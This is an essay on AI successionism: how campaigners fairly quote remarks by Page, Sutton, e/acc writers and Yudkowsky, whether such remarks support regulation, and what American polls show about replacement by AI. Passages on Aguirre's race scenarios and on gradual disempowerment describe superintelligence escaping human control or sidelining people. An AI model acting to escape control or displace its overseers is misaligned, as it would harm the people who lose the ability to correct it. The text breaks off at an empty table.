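Drum's objection to nutpicking depends on the people quoted being unimportant. An anonymous blog commenter cannot do much harm, and his obscurity suggests that nobody better known would say the same thing. Neither point applies to someone who runs a company developing advanced AI, whose reckless views would be a concern even if most of their peers were careful.

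A rare opinion can still matter if someone who runs a leading AI company holds it. Suppose five people head the leading companies, and each has a 1 to 10 per cent chance of being comfortable with human extinction, which is Andrew Critch's estimate for AI developers. The chance that at least one of the five is comfortable with it would be about 5 to 41 per cent. Company heads are not a random sample of developers, so the real chance could be higher or lower, but it could be substantial even if 90 per cent of the industry was horrified by the idea.

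This defence works only if campaigners can show that a particular person has both the attitude and the power to act on it. It doesn't require any claim about how common the attitude is. Truthdig makes such a claim when it describes a dangerous form of pro-extinctionism as "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley" and names Page as one of its powerful adherents. Page's position may be a reason to worry about him, but it is not evidence that the view is widespread.

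### What extreme examples do to people's picture of the other side

When writers quote an extremist without saying how unusual he is, their readers probably already overestimate how extreme the other side is. The best evidence for this comes from American party politics.

In *The Parties in Our Heads* (2018), the political scientists Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood asked Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups that people associate with that party. On average, respondents thought 32 per cent of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the true figure was about 6 per cent. They thought 38 per cent of Republicans earned more than $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did. When Ahler and Sood told some partisans the real figures for the other party, those partisans saw its supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

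For *The Perception Gap* (2019), More in Common, an organisation that studies political division, surveyed 2,100 American adults shortly after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans gave their own views and estimated how many people on the other side held certain opinions. On average, each side thought that about 55 per cent of its opponents held views it considered extreme, when only about 30 per cent did. The error was larger among people who posted about politics on social media. This could mean that social media distorts people's picture of their opponents, or that people with a distorted picture are more likely to post.

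An experiment can separate those explanations. In 2014 Ashley Anderson, Dominique Brossard and colleagues published one on what they called the "nasty effect". They asked 1,183 people to read the same blog post about the risks and benefits of a nanotechnology product, followed by either civil or rude comments. People who saw the rude comments ended up more divided about the product's risks.

None of these researchers studied quotations about AI, and a political party is much larger and better known than the staff of a few AI companies. But most readers have never met an AI researcher, so they have little to compare a shocking quotation with. Campaigners also have a practical reason to state how common a view is, since Ahler and Sood found that people saw their opponents as less extreme when given real figures.

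### Five checks for a quotation

Campaigners can use five checks before they publish a remark:

- Accurate wording: the person said this, or the writer names whoever reported it.
- Correct attitude: the writer does not turn a prediction into a wish, or drop a condition the speaker attached.
- Stated prevalence: the writer tells readers how common the view is, or admits that nobody knows.
- Real influence: the speaker can affect how companies build AI, and the writer does not exaggerate that power.
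- A conclusion no wider than the evidence: a remark by one person supports a claim about that person.

How much each check matters depends on what the writer is trying to prove. For example, someone who only wants to show that successionists exist can skip the influence check. The table applies the checks to four remarks or accounts that campaigners and journalists have used.

| Remark | Wording | Attitude | Prevalence | Influence | Widest fair conclusion |
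|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page, to Musk | Second-hand, and the accounts differ | Welcoming digital life; accepting extinction only in Musk's account | One man | Ran Google at the time | A powerful executive reportedly welcomed digital successors |
| Sutton, in interviews | Recorded or given to named journalists | Predicting and welcoming, with conditions | He speaks for himself | Great as a scientist, limited as an executive | A leading AI scientist welcomes succession |
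| The founding e/acc post | Published by its authors | Accepting, welcoming and pursuing a non-biological future | "Parts of e/acc" | Admired by some investors | Some e/acc writers give biological humanity no special claim |
| Harris's anonymous account | Impossible to check | Several attitudes run together | "Many" of an unknown number | Very great, if the account is true | Journalists should put the question to company leaders |

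#### Page: fair with attribution

A careful campaigner could write that, according to Max Tegmark, who was there, Page called digital life a desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos. That sentence names the witness and keeps to what he reported. A campaigner who cites Musk's testimony that Page would accept human extinction needs to name Musk and mention his lawsuit.

Improving Page's position for him would also be a mistake. *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls this an iron man: replacing a poor argument with a better one and presenting it as what the speaker meant. A defender might say that Page must have been thinking only of conscious machines that would treat people well. Nobody reports that he said so, and adding that condition would make his critics seem to have attacked a straw man.

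Page headed Google when he argued with Musk. He stepped down as chief executive of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2019 but has kept a large share of the shareholder votes. It is fair to quote him as evidence of what one of the most powerful people in AI reportedly thought in 2015, but not as evidence that Google is trying to replace people, because nobody has linked the remark to a decision he made there.

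#### Sutton: fair if his conditions stay in

Sutton did say the words attributed to him, and he has repeated the general idea often enough to show that it was not a slip of the tongue. The greater risk is that a writer makes him sound indifferent to mass killing by leaving out his conditions, which were that change should be voluntary and that extinction "would be OK" only if people were holding the universe back.

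Laboratories throughout the industry use the reinforcement learning methods he helped develop, but an engineer can use those methods without sharing his philosophy. Campaigners can fairly quote him as a leading scientist who welcomes succession, but not as a spokesman for the companies that use his work. He gives reasons for his view, so a campaigner who quotes him should be ready to answer them.

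#### The e/acc post: fair for its authors, unfair for the movement

Beff Jezos and bayeslord attribute their post-humanism only to "parts of e/acc", so a quotation that drops those words attributes the view to the whole movement. Mowshowitz's figure of 15 per cent also suggests that only a minority hold such views, although he does not give the surveys' sample sizes or wording.

Critics tend to misjudge successionists when they assume that accepting a non-biological future means accepting the death of everyone alive. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that Beff Jezos did not care enough about the prediction of human extinction to dispute it, as long as entropy increased faster. Yudkowsky said this was his own model and invited a correction. In the Fridman interview, Verdon did dispute the prediction. A campaigner can therefore quote the post to show that its authors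 do not insist on a biological future, but not to show that e/acc wants people dead.

#### Harris's account: not usable as evidence

Harris passed on what an unnamed friend had told him about unnamed leaders of AI companies. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes a "hollow man", an invented opponent with an absurd opinion, whom writers typically introduce with a phrase such as "some say". There is no evidence that Harris or his friend invented anything, but readers can't tell a truthful anonymous account from a hollow man.

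Campaigners should not quote the account as evidence of what AI leaders think. A journalist could still use it as a reason to ask each chief executive, on the record, whether it would be good for digital life to replace biological life.

### When opponents of regulation quote Yudkowsky

Safety advocates, too, have been represented by their most alarming sentences. In March 2023 *Time* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, in which Yudkowsky called for an end to all large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted immediate multinational agreements to stop the work from moving elsewhere. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

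The sentence was soon quoted out of context. Futurism skipped from his limit on computing power to "hell to pay" for violators, omitting the sentence about multinational agreements between them. Will Henshall, writing in Time itself, included the agreements in his summary of the proposal and noted that someone had raised the article at a White House press briefing.

Even in context, Yudkowsky's proposal goes well beyond ordinary treaty enforcement. A reader of the same article pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum that he would attack countries whether or not they had signed the treaty. Yudkowsky later conceded that most agreements bind only their signatories and called the idea extraordinary. He also said that he meant lawful force by governments, not private violence, and that he had not proposed the first use of nuclear weapons. It is accurate to quote him as someone prepared to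 risk war to stop AI. However, PauseAI's proposed treaty does not commit its members to bombing countries that refuse to join.

The distinction became urgent after attacks on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Someone threw an incendiary device at the house on a Friday, and two days later police arrested two more people after a reported shooting outside. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* blamed a movement whose leaders, it said, included Yudkowsky and Tegmark. The 20-year-old suspect in the Friday attack had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The article acknowledged that investigators had not confirmed a motive and that PauseAI had condemned the violence, but it concluded that people who believe AI may end civilisation have "no logical ceiling on justified action".

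The writer makes the error that e/acc's defender complained about, attributing what he thinks a belief implies to people who deny it. The implication is also doubtful, because someone who judges acts by their consequences would have to ask whether a firebomb could stop AI companies. It might just as easily turn the public against the people warning about extinction. Membership of a public chat server also doesn't show what the other members believe. Shapira, in *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, says that when the man wrote about taking matters into his own hands, others on the server told him clearly that this was not what they did. Shapira is a PauseAI member and was writing from memory, so anyone relying on his account should check the messages.

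His guest, the investor Steven Balik, said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". That fits Yudkowsky's sentence about military strikes on data centres, but Balik said it during a debate about who was responsible for the attacks on Altman, so listeners could easily think he meant that Yudkowsky supported terrorism. When Shapira objected that he was escalating, Balik answered that it was "all nonsense".

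Politicians and newspapers have drawn even wider conclusions. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump called people who warn that AI will destroy the world "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". The New York Post warned that some advocates of a slowdown, including Dario Amodei, had connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which charitable efforts do the most good and whose best-known supporters include the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. A connection to the movement is even weaker evidence of a person's views on AI than a quotation is.

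Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, show a fairer way for opponents to use Yudkowsky's views. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and were answering critics who say that it will destroy the world. They acknowledge that no single text unites the AI safety community, explain that they chose Yudkowsky because they consider him its central figure, and respond to the book he wrote with Nate Soares. Readers therefore know whose views are being challenged and why. But the choice limits what the three can conclude, because Yudkowsky is almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. Refuting his case would not answer someone who thinks the chance is 5 per cent and considers that far too high.

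## Do the remarks support the case for regulation?

Remarks that welcome humanity's replacement give governments a good reason not to leave AI safety to the companies' own judgement. They support the rest of the case for regulation much less, because a person's opinion of humanity does not show how dangerous superintelligence would be or whether a law restricting it would work.

Campaigners seldom set out the whole argument. Written as steps, it looks like this:

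1. Some people with power over AI development accept or welcome humanity's replacement by AI.
2. Their attitude affects what they build, or how much risk they take with other people's lives.
3. The public has not agreed to replacement, or to the risk of it.
4. Governments should therefore impose binding rules on AI companies from outside.

Someone could accept the claims about attitudes, risk and consent and still reject the conclusion because they expect binding rules to fail or do more harm than good.

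### Do powerful people hold this attitude?

At least a few leaders of AI companies seem to have thought it acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Larry Page ran Google when, by Max Tegmark's account, he welcomed digital life as the next step in evolution. Elon Musk owned an AI company when he called the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader". Richard Sutton has said more on the subject than either of them, but he does not run a leading laboratory.

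Sam Altman has the power, but his attitude is harder to establish. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* contrasts his recent promise to build tools that "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them", with his 2017 post about merging with machines. The writer thinks Altman made the promise to calm people worried about losing their jobs. The article also reports that he has signed up with Nectome to have his brain uploaded when he dies. His wish to live on as software doesn't show that he wants anyone else to disappear.

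Since the evidence about individuals is so patchy, it helps to estimate the chance that at least one of the people in charge welcomes replacement, even if that attitude is rare. Suppose that ten people make the most important decisions about AI, and that each has a 5 per cent chance of welcoming replacement. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, although it falls within the range that Andrew Critch estimated for AI developers. If the ten form their views independently, the chance that at least one welcomes replacement is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

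But the leaders of AI companies do not form their views independently. They have worked for one another, shared investors and argued at the same parties. If all ten always agreed, there would be a 5 per cent chance that all of them welcomed replacement and a 95 per cent chance that none did.

The truth is probably in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that successionism has become fashionable among these leaders. Each leader has a 32 per cent chance of welcoming AI replacing humanity if it has, and a 2 per cent chance if it hasn't. The average is still 5 per cent.

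| How the ten people's views are related | Chance that at least one welcomes replacement | Chance that three or more do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 1% |
| Partly shared, through fashion | 26% | 7% |
| Identical | 5% | 5% |

If the ten tend to share views, it is less likely that any of them is a successionist, but more likely that several are. A lone successionist has nine colleagues or rivals who might object, whereas several might encourage one another. Campaigners who say the idea is spreading through the industry's social circles cannot also use the 40 per cent figure, which assumes it does not spread.

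None of these figures is the chance that somebody will try to replace humanity. A chief executive who welcomes replacement in the distant future still answers to investors, employees and the law, and may make the same decisions this year as one who doesn't. If only one in five people with the attitude would act on it and succeed, each of the ten would have a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Assuming independence again, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 10 per cent, compared with a 40 per cent chance that at least one holds the attitude. That would still be alarming if the result were irreversible, but it depends on guesses about both beliefs and behaviour.

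### How an attitude could change the risks someone takes

Two developers can agree on how likely a new system is to replace people and still make different decisions about building it, because they disagree about how bad replacement would be. Let B be the benefit a developer expects if the system works as intended, L the loss if it replaces people, and p the probability of replacement. A developer who weighs these against each other will go ahead if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, that is, if p is less than B/(B + L).

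A developer who thinks replacement would be 99 times as bad as success would be good will stop once the risk of replacement reaches 1 per cent. One who thinks the loss would equal the benefit will accept any risk below 50 per cent, and one who sees no loss in replacement will go ahead at any risk short of certainty. Successionists could therefore be dangerous without plotting against humanity, because they may be willing to run risks that other people would refuse.

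By the same calculation, other attitudes can be equally dangerous. A developer who cares little about strangers, or who expects a rival to build the system anyway, will also put a low value on L. Some successionists would be more careful, such as Daniel Faggella, who would count an unworthy successor as a loss.

The best-documented effect of any of these remarks is the founding of OpenAI. If Musk's testimony about his reasons is true, Page's attitude mainly led to a new competitor for Google.

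Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that successionism eases developers' discomfort about the dangers of AI. If he is right, successionism is a result of building AI instead of a reason for it. One commenter objected that many successionists reached their view by reasoning carefully about consciousness and value. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he describes, and that consciousness and value are such hard subjects that people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position.

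If Kulveit is right, removing successionists from AI companies would not remove the pressures that produced them. But a belief that people adopt for comfort can still affect what they do. Someone who is uneasy about their work may slow down or resign, and a story that makes them the hero removes that unease.

### The danger does not depend on anyone's motives

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes a case for binding rules that would hold even if nobody wanted AI to replace humanity. Aguirre is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, though the essay gives his own views. He is most worried about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which he defines as AI that combines great autonomy, breadth and skill. He argues that companies and countries are racing to build AGI because each expects to gain power from it, but that AGI would absorb power instead.

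According to Aguirre, the race can end in only four ways:

- An agreement or outside force stops it.
- One competitor wins and prevents the others from continuing.
- The competitors destroy one another's ability to continue.
- Several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time.

He expects the attempt to win outright to provoke sabotage or war, because rival governments would see a competitor's success as a threat to their existence. If several competitors reach superintelligence, he expects them to lose control of it. He compares a person commanding superintelligence to a fern commanding General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wanted, the fern could not understand or direct what the company did.

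The comparison assumes that superintelligence would be as far beyond people as people are beyond plants. Aguirre admits that the formal results behind his claim are less thorough than those of pure mathematics, and he hopes that some very different kind of system might one day be provably safe. But his argument concerns what the technology could do, so even a developer who loves humanity would have to answer it.

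People could also lose control without an accident or a war. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages give workers money to spend, and governments that depend on workers' taxes have reason to listen to them. If AI did the work, companies could profit without employees and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies. Institutions would then have less reason to look after people, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. This could happen without anyone wanting it, as in Dean Ball's account of competition between companies.

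If accidents and competition are enough to justify regulation, campaigners gain little by also citing successionists' remarks to accuse developers of wanting to replace people.

The remarks become relevant when a company offers its good judgement as an alternative to the law. A chemical plant needs safety inspections even if its manager is conscientious. But if the company proposed to inspect itself, people living nearby would want to know if the manager did not care whether the town survived. Aguirre says that AI companies often claim to favour reasonable regulation but nearly always oppose any particular proposal. A remark that welcomes AI replacing humanity is evidence about whether such a company deserves the trust it asks for.

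A company can answer an argument about its motives more easily than an argument about danger. Altman, Alexandr Wang and Dario Amodei could all reply that they want people to stay in control, and a campaigner who had relied only on their supposed wish to replace humanity would have little argument left.

Some American legislators have avoided this problem by relying on warnings. After Wang wrote in November 2026 that people could lose control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked how many more of the industry's engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that she called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Wang also rejected a handover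 to AI in his post, but this did not weaken Ansari's argument, because she was quoting him about the danger.

### Has the public agreed?

No electorate has voted to let AI replace humanity, and Aguirre says that developers have left nearly everyone out of the discussion. Opinion polls can measure how many people object, but people who have never considered the question have not consented either.

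Voters can usually restrict a technology after it causes harm, but not if AI has already taken control of the government or the economy. The case for asking them in advance therefore depends on whether replacement would be irreversible. It is much weaker for products such as a chatbot that gives bad advice.

People could also consent to every step without consenting to the result. Kulveit and colleagues describe customers choosing cheaper products, companies choosing better managers and governments choosing faster officials until people have little influence left. Ball similarly warned, in the lecture OpenAI published, that wise decisions at every step might still lead to an outcome people dislike. Campaigners who appeal to consent therefore have to ask the public about the outcome as well as individual products.

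Sutton's condition that change should be voluntary can help campaigners argue for regulation, because a law or treaty is one of the few ways millions of people can refuse something together. A campaigner could fairly quote him in support of a public decision, as long as they also mentioned that he hopes the public will accept the change.

Aguirre thinks people would lose little by refusing for now, because almost everyone could still enjoy the benefits once developers had found a safe way to provide them. The exceptions would include people who die of diseases that a more powerful AI might have cured. He answers that narrower tools could speed up medical research without AGI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, is one such tool. It is uncertain whether these tools could find cures as quickly, so the public would have to decide how much delay to accept for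 greater safety.

### If succession is inevitable, can any rule hold?

Campaigners who quote Sutton welcoming succession should expect opponents to quote his argument that it is inevitable, and they need an answer to it. If nobody can stop researchers from reaching superintelligence, a ban would only disadvantage the countries that obeyed it.

People who reject succession sometimes use similar language. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable", though he doubts that society is mature enough for it. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Keep the Future Human (with Anthony Aguirre)* (2025) warns that unchecked development will "almost inevitably" lead to human replacement. This prediction is compatible with a ban because it covers only unchecked development. Aguirre himself calls the supposed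 inevitability of AGI "a choice masquerading as fate".

Aguirre bases his hope on hardware, because developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips to train the most powerful systems and only a few companies can supply them. ASML alone makes the machines that etch the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them. Aguirre proposes using the chips themselves to enforce the rules. For instance, a monitoring station could send a chip a message and time how long it takes to return a reply signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Similar mechanisms could stop a chip from joining a large cluster or from running without a renewed licence.

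In March 2025 Aguirre suggested a limit of 10^27 calculations for training a system, and another on how fast it could run. He acknowledges that a fixed limit would become less useful as software improved. One study he cites found that the computing needed to reach a given performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most advanced AI, developers would need only about a hundredth as much computing after five years (1/2.5^5). Regulators would then have to lower the training limit to about 10^25 to keep out the same systems, and the rules would apply to ever smaller groups of chips.

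The limits would also depend on cooperation between the United States and China. Aguirre says that great powers have rarely been stopped from developing technologies they badly want. He is more hopeful about cases where they chose not to develop something, such as armies of cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. He thinks each government would have to conclude for itself that superintelligence would take away its power. He argues that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals near the end of the Cold War after realising that even an unanswered nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker.

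Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about rules that merely limit AI's influence. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a rule the more profit they would lose by following it. Countries that gave up the economic benefits might also fall behind those that did not.

This partly supports Sutton, but a temporary rule can still be worth having. His prediction is about the long run, so a treaty could hold for thirty years without disproving it. That time would let researchers learn how to control AI and let everyone else decide whether they wanted a successor to humanity.

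### Rules that concentrate power

Binding rules could leave a handful of companies or officials in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Ball opposes a handover to AI but has doubts about direct regulation. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he prefers agreements and incentives because he fears that a prohibition would drive development underground, as happened with drugs. The reviewer replied that taxpayers would be paying a few companies not to destroy the human world. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball said that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

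Reacting to problems works well when people still have the power to react, but it takes time. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act came into force about three and a half years after it was proposed. Ball himself thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years, so governments may not have many chances to learn from mistakes.

Some rules concentrate power more than others. A licence lets approved companies build what others may not, whereas a cap applies to everyone. If licensing cut the ten decision-makers in the earlier example to three, the chance that at least one welcomed AI replacing humanity would fall from 40 to about 14 per cent. But each of the three would control far more of the technology and have fewer rivals to object.

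Aguirre admits that his cap would give governments so much control over computing that it would look like nationalisation. He thinks this is safer than letting governments merge with AI companies and take over the software itself. He would also support public and non-profit AI developers, and suggests that governments tax AI companies and use the money to buy shares in them and pay dividends to citizens.

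Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on such payments. Citizens who depend on the state for income have less power over it than citizens whose taxes pay for it, so a government that protected people from the economy could become harder for them to control.

### Safety advocates who would accept a successor

Safety advocates disagree about whether AI should ever replace humanity. Some object to a successor that arrives too soon, by force or without consent, and others object to any successor.

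Scott Alexander belongs to the first group. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, he imagines scientists detecting an alien fleet that intends to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams and better technology than ours. Alexander would still defend humanity, and he bets that Page would too. He compares people who resist the aliens to Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out, and thinks it would be strange to call either group prejudiced. In his view, the aliens' willingness to kill would show that they were less superior than they believed.

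The example is a good answer to the charge of speciesism, but it concerns an attack. It does not apply to the peaceful process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose their influence without anyone breaking the law. Alexander's condition that AI should not replace people by force would not rule out that process.

The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, has long warned about threats to human survival but is also open to humanity having a successor. *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, presents humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors. Its title makes consciousness a condition of giving way.

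Aguirre opposes building a "successor species" now, but his position is less absolute than his title suggests. Near the end he writes that humanity could decide to go further, with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue. Elsewhere he imagines that people may eventually choose to develop systems less like tools and more like "wise and powerful benefactors". He insists that humanity as a whole should make that decision, rather than companies and countries making it by default as they race one another. He and Alexander could therefore support the same restrictions today, although Alexander has argued against a permanent ban.

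*Why I Am Not a Successionist* makes a more fundamental objection. Its writer prefers humanity for the same reason people prefer their own relatives, and would not sterilise or kill family members to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. On this view, it does not matter how admirable humanity's successor is. The essay accepts only extremely gradual improvement of human beings.

A successionist could reply that people also use loyalty to their own kind to excuse mistreating outsiders. But people can refuse to be replaced without claiming a right to harm anyone. It would be harder to justify keeping control if conscious AIs already existed and people could do so only by denying them freedom. That is a good reason not to create conscious AIs before deciding what people would owe them.

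### Which rules each reason supports

These disagreements matter because a rule should last as long as the reason for it. Each reason in the table supports different rules, and all but one could eventually stop applying.

| Reason for regulation | Rules it supports | When the reason would no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| Some industry leaders welcome replacement | Outside inspections, compulsory reporting, personal liability for misconduct | When nobody with that attitude had power over AI |
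| Superintelligence could escape control or start a war | Limits on computing power, approval before training, strict liability, an international treaty | When developers could guarantee control and governments trusted one another |
| Competition is removing people from decisions | Compulsory human decisions in critical matters, limits on what AI may own, taxes on AI revenue | When institutions served people without needing their work |
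| The public has not consented | A ban until the public agrees | When the public had made an informed choice |
| Humanity should never give way | A permanent ban on building a successor, even a safe one | Never |

Successionists' remarks bear directly only on the rules in the first row, as Aguirre's liability proposals illustrate. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its most dangerous systems cause even if it was careful, so its leaders' opinions make no difference. He would also hold executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A court would then have to consider what an executive knew and intended. If a company had ignored a warning and people had died, a recording of its chief executive saying that human extinction would be acceptable could help to show indifference to the risk. Musk's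 account of what Page said at a party would be much weaker evidence.

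## What do polls show about being replaced by AI?

Large majorities of Americans say that people should stay in control of AI, and most would delay or ban superintelligence. Pollsters have asked much less often whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Most of the evidence therefore comes from questions about human control, extinction or jobs, which don't show what people would think of AI replacing humanity peacefully.

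### Should people stay in charge?

One question in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) comes close to asking about AI replacing humanity. The institute polled 1,004 likely American voters through online panels on 19 and 20 February, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Asked to choose between two statements, 80 per cent chose the one that began "AI should serve people, not replace them," 10 per cent chose the one that said AI progress should move fast, with few restrictions, and 10 per cent were not sure.

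Only the opening words of the first statement mentioned replacement. The rest called for limits on concentrated power, protection for children, privacy rights and accountability for companies, so a parent worried about chatbots might have chosen it without thinking about humanity's future. The second statement defended light regulation, so people who want AI to replace humanity had no statement to choose. The summary in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) claims that voters "reject the AI race focused on human replacement", which goes further than the question allows.

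The same poll included simpler statements. 83 per cent agreed that "humanity must remain in control of AI" and choose what to delegate to it, while 14 per cent were not sure and about 4 per cent disagreed. On whether AI development must not irreversibly reduce people's agency over their future, which is close to a description of handover, 72 per cent agreed and 21 per cent were not sure.

Pollsters who aren't campaigning on AI get similar answers about control. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Ohioans don't want AI to control us* (King and Gavazzi, 2026) found support for human control across party lines among 501 adults in Ohio.

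People also resist handing over smaller decisions. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March, 80 per cent said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. Asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81 per cent wanted to rely on both, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on the AI alone. Most Americans therefore seem to want to use AI, but not to accept the self-driving-car argument that it should decide wherever it performs better.

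Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also found that nearly three-quarters of adults had used at least one major AI tool, but that adults were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them.

Larry Page's reported complaint about speciesism raises the question of whether machines could ever deserve the same consideration as people. In the institute's poll, 70 per cent agreed that AI systems should not receive legal personhood or be designed to deserve it. But Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that 38 per cent of American adults in 2023 supported legal rights for sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. Both results can be right, because legal rights can be much narrower than personhood, and people answering the second question had to assume that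 the AI could feel. People can also support legal rights for sentient AI without wanting AI to replace humanity.

### Should anyone build superintelligence?

The polling firm Public First asked Americans about superintelligence in 2024. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports that 23 per cent thought trying to create one was a good idea, and that 44 per cent had not known that leading laboratories were trying. Some of the 77 per cent who did not call it a good idea were unsure, so they were not all opponents.

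From 29 September to 5 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults when, if ever, superhuman AI should be developed, after giving them short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), says that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted it as quickly as possible.

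The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI on conditions with people who would never accept it. The institute gave separate shares for expert-level AI, with 17 per cent saying never and 40 per cent wanting a halt until it was safe. If opinion about superhuman AI divides in a similar way, most of the 64 per cent want proof of safety. That doesn't show whether they would object to a safe AI that ran the world well.

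In the institute's February 2026 poll, 69 per cent supported prohibiting superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific agreement that it was safe. Nine per cent were against and 24 per cent were not sure. Support was similar in older surveys. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported on a 2023 survey apparently commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation. In that survey, 63 per cent of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, 16 per cent were against and 21 per cent didn't know. Anthis and colleagues also found 63 per cent in favour of banning smarter-than-human AI that year. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building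 superintelligent AI.

Fewer people want to stop AI development in general. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, Public First asked 2,064 adults whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 per cent favoured a pause, 31 per cent favoured carrying on and 22 per cent didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults taken the same week, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

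In 2024, Dupont and colleagues asked people to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if that let a country like China take the lead. Forty-three per cent chose the frontier and 35 per cent chose responsible development. Campaigners can claim majority support for holding back superintelligence, but they have less evidence that voters would accept falling behind China to do it.

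### Extinction and jobs

Polls between October 2025 and October 2026 found that between a third and nearly three-quarters of Americans feared that AI could destroy humanity. The lowest figure, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, comes from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll in which 33 per cent said the growth of AI carried a "high risk" of human extinction. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, a total of 63 per cent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the highest figure, with 73 per cent concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

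These figures differ mainly because the questions set different thresholds. Someone who sees a moderate risk counts in Politico's 63 per cent but not in ABC's 33. People can also be concerned about something they think unlikely, as parents are about kidnapping. YouGov asked even more broadly whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41 per cent were, including people who had nuclear weapons in mind.

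Quinnipiac and CBS News both found that Americans worry more about people using AI to harm others than about AI acting on its own. Fear of AI is therefore a poor measure of opposition to succession. Someone can fear that terrorists will use AI to make a virus without objecting to Sutton's vision of the future, or even having heard of it.

For many people, "being replaced by AI" probably means losing a job. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. Among workers, 30 per cent were concerned that AI would make their own job obsolete, up from 21 per cent. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody. If he agreed that AI should not replace people, he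 could be thinking of either outcome.

This ambiguity affects the institute's 2025 survey, which reports "replacement" and "extinction" as top reasons people gave for not developing advanced AI. The institute says the most popular reasons concerned extinction, enfeeblement and concentrated power, so some people were evidently thinking about more than their wages. But campaigners can't tell how many from the word "replacement" alone.

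The table separates the four subjects. Unless it says otherwise, the people polled were American adults.

| Subject | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
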